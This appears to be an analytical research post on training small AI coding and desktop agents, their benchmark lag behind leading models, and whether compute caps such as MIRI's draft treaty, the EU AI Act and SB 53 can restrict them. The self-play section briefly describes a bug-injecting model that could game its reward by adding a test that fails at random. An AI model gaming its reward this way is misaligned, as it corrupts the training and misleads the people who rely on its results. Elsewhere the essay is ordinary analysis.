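The tenfold saving applies to only a small part of the total compute. At 40% efficiency, DeepSWE's training hours amount to at most 1.3 × 10²² operations. Pre-training Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens took about 6.9 × 10²⁴, so reinforcement learning added about 0.2%. A developer who lost access to teacher models could use ten times as much compute for this stage and hardly come any closer to a cap. It is less certain whether the same method can reach scores of 60% or 70%, because DeepSWE passed 40% by only two points.

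In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) also removed the human-written tasks. They trained one 32B model in two roles, updating the same parameters for both. As the injector, the model explores a working project, finds out how to run the tests, breaks the code and weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. As the solver, it sees the broken code and the tests the injector removed, and has to make those tests pass.

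The injector's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − 1.8s, if some attempts succeed and some fail

r = −0.8, if all succeed or all fail

r = −1, if the bug is invalid

The injector earns 0.78 if one of eight attempts succeeds and −0.35 if six do. This reward should favour bugs that are hard but solvable, although the solver learned almost as well when the injector's reward depended only on whether the bug was valid.

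Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, both well above the noise of about two points. The model stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written issues and tests in the same projects.

The starting model was CWM-sft, a supervised fine-tuned version of Meta's Code World Model. That fine-tuning may have included learning from a teacher model, so this experiment also doesn't show how far a model could get without one.

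Wei and colleagues doubt that self-play can continue indefinitely. A capable enough injector could add a test that fails at random, at whatever rate maximizes its reward, and the solver would learn nothing from it. They recommend stopping well before that point and basing the bugs on a wide range of real code.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Whether a small agent counts as cheap depends on how much of the teacher's training its total includes. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add up the student's training, the teacher's work for the student and the teacher's own training. Adapted to trajectories, their sum is approximately

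C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × G + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the active parameters of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are their training tokens. G is the number of tokens the teacher reads and writes while making trajectories.

Ahmad and colleagues trained one of their agents, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, on trajectories from a single teacher model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22.0% to 56.0%.

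- **The student's own training:** 3 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens give 6.5 × 10²³ operations. One pass through the trajectories adds 2.8 × 10²⁰.
- **The trajectories:** The teacher wrote about 3.9 billion tokens. Coding agents read roughly three times as much as they write, judging by a sample that Shen and colleagues analysed, so G is about 15.6 billion. Generating the trajectories took 2 × (10 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10⁹), or 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations.
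- **The teacher's training:** Alibaba hasn't published the token count. If it was also 36 trillion, the total is 2.2 × 10²⁴.

| What the total includes | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the student's own |
|---|---|---|
| The student and its trajectories, with the teacher's training left out | 6.5 × 10²³ | 1.0 |
| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's training (ten students share it) | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 |
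| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 |
| The same, plus both models that Alibaba used to distil Qwen3 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 22 |

The trajectories themselves add only about a two-thousandth of the student's own compute. Nearly all of the difference between the rows comes from how much of the teacher's training is counted toward the student. If the teacher is a popular model with many other uses, even a tenth is probably too large a share for one student. The last row comes closest to counting all the training that had to happen before this agent could exist, but it leaves out the Qwen2.5 models that generated some of the pre-training text.

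The example also weakens the assumption that training a teacher would exceed a compute cap while training its student would not. On these figures, the 122B teacher took less than a third as much compute to train as the dense Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE's starting model. A cap of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would have allowed the teacher and blocked the 32B model.

Busbridge and colleagues' experiments suggest that teachers save compute in pre-training too, but aren't essential. Given enough compute, a model trained directly on text always did as well as a distilled one. If a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, it gets a better student by using all the compute to train the student directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will have other uses. The experiments tested text prediction in models of up to 12.6B parameters, so the results may not carry over to agent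 skills.

### Teachers that are already public

A compute cap can't recall teacher models whose weights are already public. Anyone with eight H100 processors can run GLM-4.5-Air, and two are enough if its parameters are compressed. A company can shut off a closed model, but the trajectories people have already collected from it will still work as training data.

Developers can use published trajectories instead of running a teacher themselves. Ai2 has published more than 200,000, with the full recipe for making more, and Ahmad and colleagues have published another 207,489 in nine programming languages. Training the student on one pass through the trajectories in the accounting example would take a single H100 about eight days at 40% efficiency. A limit on further training of existing models would have to be below 3 × 10²⁰ operations to prevent this, or roughly a two-thousandth of the student's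 pre-training compute.

Small agents could also improve a good deal by learning more from these teachers, even if nobody ever trained a better one. Open-SWE-Agent trails MiniMax-M2.5 by about 18 points on SWE-bench Verified and by about as much on SWE-bench Pro (36.8% against 55.4%). Differences between the harnesses may account for some of that gap, and a 30B-A3B model may be too small to close all of it.

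A cap would have more effect on tasks that no public model can do yet. Shen and colleagues expect a student to exceed its teacher only slightly, if at all, and think reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve further once no stronger teacher exists. Small agents would then have to produce the first successful attempts themselves, and SkyRL-8B did badly at this.

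## What the small agents still cannot do

Small agents still cannot do most desktop jobs that take a person an hour or more. On long coding tasks, the best 27B model in August 2026 scored about 30 points below the leading models. Small models have often matched a leading model's score in less than a year, so these gaps may close. The gaps fit the view that small models catch up only on earlier tasks, but that view also requires them to last. There is little sign yet of an agent below 4B parameters that works well alone.

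### Desktop jobs that take an hour and a half

The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes, which is too short to test whether an agent can finish a long job. In June 2026, XLANG Lab published a harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0*, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 on the original.

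In one task, the agent must file a travel expense claim. It reads the company's policy in a PDF guide, finds the right amounts among messy receipts, matches them to emails and bank charges, and looks up employee details that appear only in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting. A second language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts.

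Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and there are two ways to report the result. Epoch AI uses the stricter one, full completion, which is the share of tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The two can be far apart:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
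| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Qwen3.7-Plus scored 73.3% on OSWorld-Verified, about what the students scored on the original tasks, but completed only three of the 108 longer tasks. It ran with its reasoning switched off while the Claude models used their maximum setting, so its ability is probably higher than this result suggests. Still, a good score on two-minute tasks is poor evidence that an agent can do longer ones.

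XLANG Lab's table has no models in the 27B to 35B range. The earliest result at that size comes from *StateAct*, which reports on SFR-CUA, an internal 31B model. The model scored 66.9% on OSWorld-Verified and 7.6% on OSWorld 2.0, or 43.2% on OSWorld 2.0 with a different harness. These are almost certainly partial scores, because Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 26.9% of the tasks in the same harness.

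The harness has the model work mainly through code, reading and changing files and application data directly. The model calls a separate screen-clicking agent only when needed, hands parts of the job to fresh copies of itself so that no single history grows too long, and checks the saved result before finishing. With the harness, SFR-CUA trailed Opus 4.8 by 18 points, down from 47. Much of what the small model had lacked was a way to organise a long job, which the surrounding software could provide. The remaining 18 points are a better measure of the difference between the models.

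Yutori, which builds computer-use agents, has since done much better with a 27B model, Navigator n2, released on 26 August 2026. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) reports a partial score of 65.2%, ten points more than Opus 4.8 had in June, at an API cost of $1.46 per task, compared with about $72 for Opus 4.8. Yutori sells access to n2 through an API, so the model doesn't count towards the trend in open-weight models, but its score shows that 27 billion parameters are enough to reach this level.

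The best models had also improved. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), last updated on 3 September, ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first with 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra second with 72.6%. Both are partial scores with a limit of 500 steps. The list predates H Company's Holo4, whose open-weight 27B model is the closest counterpart to n2.

Yutori doesn't report how many tasks n2 fully completed. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks when its partial score was 54.8%, and 26.9% when the StateAct harness raised its partial score to 61.6%. Extending that trend to n2's partial score of 65.2% gives a completion rate of about 30%. The true rate could be well below that, because models with similar partial scores can have different completion rates. When Opus 4.8 was limited to one action per step, its partial score was about the same as GPT-5.5's, but it completed 18.5% of the tasks while GPT-5.5 completed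 13.0%. n2 probably leaves at least two thirds of the tasks unfinished.

Small models can now benefit from longer attempts. The 7B desktop agents of 2025 gained nothing from more than 50 steps, but n2's partial score rose from 45.5% with 150 steps to 62.0% with 300.

The training of n2 was also fairly modest in scale. Yutori generated more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications in two months, and used its own agents to find out what each program could do and to look for flaws in the automatic checks. It trained n2 first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on increasingly hard tasks. An open-weight developer could probably do the same with Qwen3.8-27B, which scores within a point of n2 on OSWorld-Verified.

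Yutori is also exploring a possible solution to the problem that held back SkyRL-8B, which had too few successes to learn from. The method is on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information about the task typically teaches a copy without it. In Yutori's experiments, this method reached its best performance four times faster than reinforcement learning on groups of attempts, and it was particularly efficient on tasks the model had never solved.

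### Where long desktop jobs go wrong

The large models failed on OSWorld 2.0 mainly because they lost track of instructions they had read earlier, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and finished without checking their work. Trouble with clicking or writing code played little part. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

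The agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in the analysis completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Partial scores stayed high even on long tasks, so the agents were doing much of the work but failing because of one or two errors.

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that progress depends less on larger models or bigger budgets than on agents that keep track of the whole task and catch their own mistakes. If so, small models can probably learn much of this, since n2's developers trained it specifically in long-term planning. But XLANG Lab didn't test a series of models that differed only in size, so we can't tell from its results how much a larger model helps.

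### Long coding tasks

DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the data company Datacurve, has 113 long tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model can't have memorised a fix from a project's history. The checks test what the program does, not whether its code resembles a particular solution, so a correct repair with an unexpected function name should pass, though it might fail on SWE-bench Verified.

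In May 2026, the first DeepSWE results showed wider gaps between models than SWE-bench Pro had. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the leading developers' models spanned 30 points on SWE-bench Pro and 70 on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, scored zero, down from 39% on SWE-bench Pro.

Small open-weight models looked likely to follow the same pattern as Haiku until Qwen3.8-27B came out. On version 1.1, which has the same tasks with revised grading, Qwen3.6-27B scored 13.3%, or about 15 of the 113 tasks. Four months after that model came out, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2%, or about 48 tasks. Qwen ran both in the same harness, Claude Code, so the test setup doesn't explain the improvement. With this many tasks, chance might account for about ten points of the 29-point difference, but not all of it.

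The new model has almost as large a lead over Qwen3.7-Plus, which scored 14.2% and was one of Alibaba's strongest models of any size in May. Whatever Alibaba changed between April and August improved performance on long coding tasks far more than extra parameters had.

The leading models are still well ahead of the small ones. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists 72.7% for GPT-5.6 in July, about 31 points above Qwen3.8-27B's 42.2%. In April the gap was nearly twice as large, if GPT-5.5's 70% on the first version of the benchmark is a fair guide. By November the top scores had risen to 79.0% for Meta's Muse Wonder Full and 77.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Qwen3.8-27B's score equals the lowest of the 32 listed.

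A newer small model may have done better. In October the site added a Meta model that scored 60.0%. The model has a page on Hugging Face, where developers publish open-weight models, but the site's entry doesn't give its size. Harnesses also differ across the list. Datacurve runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, and a sibling model, Qwen3.8-Flash, did better in that harness than in Claude Code. If the same is true of Qwen3.8-27B, 42.2% understates what it can do.

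Results on other long tests are similar. Qwen3.6-27B completed 10.6% of tasks in one attempt on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional work across many kinds of software, and Qwen3.8-27B completed 20.4%. On NL2Repo-Bench, which tests generating code for a whole project, the older model scored 36.2% and the newer one 42.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.6%, so the newer model roughly halved the gap. Qwen blocked commands to download the finished project during this test.

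### How many months small models are behind

Gaps in points between small and leading models are hard to compare across benchmarks, especially near the top of an easy one. An alternative is to measure how much earlier a leading model reached the small model's score.

| Test | Small model | Date | Earlier leading model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-20b, 60.7% | Aug 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | 6 months |
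| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-27B, 77.2% | Apr 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | 7 months |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Qwen3.8-27B, 42.3% | Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | At least 6 months |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3.8-27B, 42.2% | Aug 2026 | GPT-5.4, by May 2026 | At least 3 months |
| OSWorld-Verified | Qwen3.8-27B, 84.3% | Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5, between late May and early Aug 2026 | Under 3 months |
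| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Navigator n2, 65.2% (not open-weight) | Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5, between late June and late Aug 2026 | About 2 months or less |

The lags marked "at least" could be longer, because an older model might have reached the same score if someone had tested it. For example, GPT-5.4 was already on sale when DeepSWE came out in May, and it scored 56%. The OSWorld 2.0 figure has the same weakness, since it is based on when scores appeared rather than when models could first do the work.

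Small agents' lag in coding looks fairly steady at about half a year, but their lag in desktop work has shortened. Qwen3.6-27B scored 63.9% on OSWorld-Verified in April 2026, about seven months after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had nearly the same ability. The successor to Qwen3.6-27B lagged by less than three months. Part of the shortening is probably a ceiling effect, but the lag is also short on OSWorld 2.0, where no model is near the ceiling, which suggests there are other causes.

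These results partly support the view that small models only catch up with earlier tasks. At nearly every date, the best models can do things that no small model can, as the performance effect predicts. But the view also holds that the minimum size stays high for demanding work, and that fits the evidence badly. DeepSWE and OSWorld 2.0, which were new in the spring and summer of 2026, exposed large gaps between small models and the best ones, and 27B models had closed much of each gap by the end of August.

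This kind of lag can be measured only for tasks that some small model can already do. In June, no model in XLANG Lab's analysis could complete any of the longest desktop tasks. Once a leading model can, small models might again follow within months, or they might reach a limit set by their size.

### Facts that do not fit in a small model

The most likely such limit is knowledge. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much knowledge a model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the text contained. A model could store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. For example, picking the right birthplace out of 1,024 equally likely towns takes 10 bits, so storing it would use at least five parameters.

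At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a 27B model can hold up to 54 billion bits and a 4B model 8 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a 7B model's capacity, 14 billion bits, exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Real models hold much less than the maximum. Models reached 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, but only about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Storing each parameter in 4 bits lowered the maximum to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, although a model well below its maximum would lose less.

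Qwen's own results show the effect of size on knowledge. Its 27B model beats the earlier, larger Qwen3.7-Plus on all eight coding and office-work tests in Qwen's main table. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the 27B model scores 30.8%, compared with 34.7% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Better training made the 27B model a better agent than its predecessor without making it as knowledgeable, which fits the earlier finding that factual recall at a given size has hardly improved since 2023.

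The usual reply is that an agent can look facts up. A coding agent can open the project's files and documentation, and a desktop agent can read the manual. In 22 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the agent has to follow a tutorial or guide, as it does in the expense claim. DeepSWE gives this reply some support. Its official runs have no internet access, so agents have only what they know and what the project contains. A 27B model tripled its score there within four months, so a fixed store of facts can't have held the earlier model back.

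Looking things up works less well when the agent doesn't know there is something to find. A programmer who has never heard of a particular security flaw, for example, has no reason to search for it when reading unfamiliar code. Reading the results also takes up space in the context window, and a small agent on a home computer has little to spare.

### Long tasks on a home computer

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an average of 224,000 tokens per OSWorld 2.0 task, far more than the roughly 64,000 that Qwen3.8-27B can hold in context on a 24 GB graphics card. GPT-5.5 wrote the fewest, about 37,000, but the screenshots it read also took up space. An agent running on such a card at home would therefore run out of context partway through many of these tasks unless it could shorten its own history. Yutori trained n2 to do this, and StateAct's use of fresh copies serves the same purpose.

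Small models also tend to write a lot. Artificial Analysis ranks Qwen3.8-27B first of 135 open-weight models between 4B and 40B on its general index, but the model used 160 million tokens on the tests, against a median of 43 million. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, producing about 22,000 tokens of reasoning and 3,000 tokens of drawing.

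That is about 20 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent that wrote as little as GPT-5.5 would spend half an hour writing on an average OSWorld 2.0 task, and one that wrote as much as Opus 4.8 would spend about three hours. A user can lower the reasoning setting, but Qwen warns that on agent tasks this may cause more failures and retries, and so take longer overall. Slow work matters little to someone who can leave the computer running overnight.

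### Below four billion parameters

The smallest agents have results only on the easier tests. Olmedo's 1.7B model scores just under 20% on SWE-bench Verified, Chai's 905M model can fix some of the easier bugs, and H Company offers a 0.8B model for computer use. These models can sometimes do a short task that no open model could have done in 2023.

Small agents would probably fail almost all longer tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero on DeepSWE despite solving more than a third of SWE-bench Pro, and a 4B model that passes 40% of the easier SWE-bench Verified is likely to be weaker than Haiku. But the best 4B score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 16 points in five months, so smaller working agents than today's are probably possible.

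Storage capacity alone doesn't rule out an agent of this size. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, a 1.7B model could hold 3.4 billion bits, which is a lot of programming knowledge if the developer leaves out most other subjects. Chai's models are an early attempt at this. But such a model lacks breadth, and a long office job may involve a bank statement, an insurance form and a piece of music software.

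Very small models may be more useful as parts of a larger system. Terminus-4B, from May 2026, is a 4B model that runs terminal commands for another agent. This can save money because the larger model doesn't have to read every line of output. StateAct divides the work in a similar way, and its screen-clicking agent was needed in only 28 of the 108 tasks. In both cases the main agent still has to plan and remember the task, which is where even the largest models did worst.

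## Whether a compute cap can keep pace

The European Union and California already use training compute to decide which models are subject to extra requirements, but only unadopted proposals would forbid a training run because of its size. The strictest would cap training at 10²⁴ operations. A developer could stay under that cap and still train an agent from scratch that scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified. An ability that takes a hundred times that much training compute today would fit under the cap in about four years at the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, or two at a faster one. Both figures assume that progress continues at the same pace once large training runs are illegal.

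### Bans and reporting thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is meant to stop anyone from building an AI far more capable than people at every mental task. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would also check that the developer used only methods on an approved list.

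*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why MIRI chose 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so MIRI picked a number well below the leading models of 2025, and it admits that this is a gamble. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars and uses about a quarter of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

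Other proposals would allow far more. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives example caps of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposes a ban above 10²⁷ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four give numbers. A 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets a cap of 10²⁵.

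The EU's AI Act uses two training-compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, not to ban models. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Its developer must, among other things, publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds further requirements. The Commission gained full powers to enforce these rules in August 2026.

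California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue over $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These duties include writing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents.

The US Congress considered several new AI bills in 2026, but none of them, as reported, would forbid training above a set amount of compute. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would also start at 10²⁶ operations, a threshold officials could change by rule. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors. Another July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate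 negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Even these milder measures had poor prospects that month, with no consensus in Congress and President Trump opposed to regulation, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026).

### Which agents fall below each line

The table compares the agents that have compute estimates with these lines. The estimates include the training of each agent and its base model, but not of its teacher models.

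| Line (operations) | What happens above it | Source of the line | Agents below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring | MIRI | None |
| 10²³ | Duties for general-purpose models | EU AI Act | None |
| 10²⁴ | Ban | MIRI | gpt-oss-20b, the 1.7B and 4B agents, Qwen3-Coder-Next |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties in the EU; a ban under Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal | EU AI Act; Al Ramiah and colleagues | The same, and probably Qwen3.8-27B |
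| 10²⁶ | Duties | SB 53; FRONTIER Act | All the small agents, and GPT-4 |
| 10²⁷ | Ban | Miotti; Aguirre | All the small agents, and GPT-4 |

Only MIRI's cap, at 10²⁴ operations, is low enough to restrict any of the small agents. It would stop a developer from training a new model like Qwen3.8-27B, which probably took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. But mixture-of-experts models can reach similar scores with less compute. Holo3-35B-A3B would exceed the cap only if its pre-training used more than about 55 trillion tokens, and Inkling 2 Mini would exceed it only if its pre-training used more than about 31 trillion.

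MIRI's separate limit on further training matters more in practice, because the base models already exist. Anyone could go on using them under the draft treaty, and could train them further with up to 10²³ operations:

- Olmedo's 4B agent took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations of further training.
- SERA's 960 hours on H100 processors come to about 1.4 × 10²¹ at 40% efficiency, including the time to generate the trajectories.
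- DeepSWE's reinforcement learning took at most 1.3 × 10²².
- The trillions of tokens of mid-training for Qwen3-Coder-Next took roughly 4 to 9 × 10²².

All four would be legal under the compute limits, and the first two are so small that nobody would have to report them. A budget of 10²³ operations is enough to train a dense 27B model on about 600 billion tokens, six times as many as Singhal and colleagues used to fine-tune a much sparser model to a score of about 60% on SWE-bench Verified.

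MIRI's cap could still serve its purpose, because MIRI never meant it to prevent agents that fix bugs or fill in spreadsheets. Preventing agents that capable would require a much lower cap, which would have had to be in place before 2025.

### How long a fixed cap would last

Suppose an ability needs F operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is F / gᵗ. The ability comes within a cap of K operations when F / gᵗ = K, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the delay:

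T = ln(F/K) / ln(g)

If F is already below K, the result is negative and the cap prevents nothing. If an ability needs 10²⁶ operations and the cap is 10²⁴, F/K is 100 and the delay depends only on g.

| Yearly fall in the requirement (g) | Where the rate comes from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Assumed, if a ban slows research a great deal | 11.4 years |
| 2.7 | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 4.6 years |
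| 3 | The rate in MIRI's plan | 4.2 years |
| 5.7 | GPT-4 to gpt-oss-20b | 2.6 years |
| 10.8 | Halving every 3.5 months | 1.9 years |
| 60 | The highest estimate that Barnett cites | 1.1 years |

The 3.5-month figure is a rate for model size, which has fallen faster than training compute, so that row is better read as a warning than as a forecast. MIRI does say more recent data point to a rate well above 3, but doesn't give a number.

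The delay is not very sensitive to F. If the true requirement were ten times higher, the cap would last another 2.1 years at g = 3. This is some comfort to a regulator who has to guess F, but lowering the cap tenfold would also add only 2.1 years, and it would hurt many more legitimate developers.

The rate g may not hold under a ban, because all the measured values come from a period when companies were spending more on training every year. Under a ban, nobody could try out a new method at full scale, and the supply of better teacher models would stop. If many improvements help only large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the years before 2023, g could fall a lot.

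For small agents, though, much of the progress has come from work that a ban on large runs would barely affect. Small teams developed SERA's training method and Mavrin's harness with modest resources. They started from models that others had trained at much greater expense, so under a ban they would eventually reach the limits of those models. No one knows how soon, because developers have never stopped releasing new base models for long enough to show this. I expect a cap would lower g but leave it well above 1 for several years.

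The formula also assumes that the compute needed declines smoothly. MIRI's plan notes that, according to Ho and colleagues, the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of about 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. One more invention like that would shorten the 4.2-year delay to 2.4 years, possibly with little warning.

### Compute spent after training

A training cap does not limit how much compute people use to run a model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that this could undermine any threshold based on training. It cites an estimate that using ten times more compute to run a model can improve it as much as three to ten times more pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might then match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much compute per task.

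Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this against public test results. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, though he gives the trade-off as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. Repeating the trade three times, to make up for a thousandfold difference in training, would take about 2,700 to 16,000 times as many tokens, a range that includes Ord's figure of 10,000.

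But Ruiloba Portilla doubts that anyone could repeat it three times. In every period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher with the same number. Ord also acknowledges these plateaus, but expects companies to keep raising the number of tokens at which they begin.

The trade between training compute and extra thinking also varies by task. gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. Extra thinking seems to help small models least on the hardest work.

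His data leave out a method that suits small coding agents well: making many attempts and keeping the best. With a hundred attempts at each task, Olmedo's 1.7B model found a fix for about half of SWE-bench Verified, and a programmer with good tests could pick out many of those fixes automatically. But desktop tasks seldom come with a ready-made test, and an agent that has already sent an email can't try again.

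The time each attempt takes limits this too. A home agent that takes half an hour per attempt would need about seven months to make 10,000 attempts. Someone with a data centre could make them in an afternoon, but a government can at least find data centres. Ord concludes that open-weight models would matter somewhat less if most of the ability came from using a lot of compute to run them. He makes an exception for people who need only a few very good answers, such as someone seeking help with a weapon.

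Ord also worries about a loop in which a developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play at the board game Go this way. A language model improved this way might gain a lot of ability even if each round of training is quite small.

Ruiloba Portilla finds this harder to dismiss. He estimates that the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given score fell about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging his data give 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Cheaper answers lower the cost of the loop, but his data can't show whether any company is running one successfully.

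Ord thinks governments should keep compute thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. He suggests adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to reason at length, though he notes that this would complicate the rules. gpt-oss-20b, which reasons at length, would fall below the second threshold too.

### Lowering the cap every year

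The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. If governments divide it by h each year, the delay becomes

T = ln(F/K) / ln(g/h)

as long as h is smaller than g. Halving the cap every year would stretch the 4.2-year delay to 11.4 years. If h matches g, the cap holds indefinitely, at least on paper.

The cap soon becomes absurdly low. If a cap of 10²⁴ operations were cut threefold every year, after ten years it would be 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 can do in about 12 hours. One reader of MIRI's explanation thought that superintelligence might take as little as 10²⁰ operations, and argued that no plan should rely on enforcing a limit that low.

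A schedule can also be wrong in either direction, because nobody can measure g in advance. MIRI's draft therefore leaves the timing to a technical body, whose head could lower the cap immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, so any lasting cut would need both to agree.

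The existing laws are slower. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year but can only recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

### Counting the compute behind the training data

Distillation lets a developer stay under a cap by using a teacher model that someone else trained. Regulators can respond by counting more of the compute that went into a model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the EU's guidelines count the compute used for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major modifications.

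These rules barely change the totals for small agents, because a teacher needs so little compute to write trajectories.

Aguirre goes further and adds all the compute used to train the teacher model. Counted this way, the Nvidia agent that Ahmad and colleagues trained would go from below MIRI's cap to above it, but would still be under Aguirre's own cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

Counting the teacher's training closes a loophole, but it is hard to enforce. The trajectories Ai2 and Nvidia have published are ordinary text files, and an inspector who finds a copy with the labels removed may not be able to tell which model wrote them. Web pages now contain a lot of AI-generated text too. Aguirre's technical appendix to Keep the Future Human stops the count wherever a person has significantly changed the material. This makes the rule workable but gives developers a reason to pay people for light editing.

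The rule could also be unfair. A university that fine-tunes a small model for medical records would have to count the compute of every large model that contributed to it. MIRI's draft handles such cases by exempting uses that officials consider safe.

### Restricting research

MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict methods for training across scattered computers and the design of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The draft calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but argues a cap cannot last without them. They are the only remedy that acts directly on g in the formula.

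They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. They also cite precedents for restricting research. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. Export rules held back private work on encryption until 1996. In 1975, biologists agreed among themselves not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

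The research behind small agents fits these precedents badly. Nuclear research needs rare materials, but SERA's results cost a small team very little, and the recipe is already public. It also isn't clear whether training a coding agent counts as a particular application. Fixing software is a narrow job, but the same skills help an agent use a desktop or do AI research.

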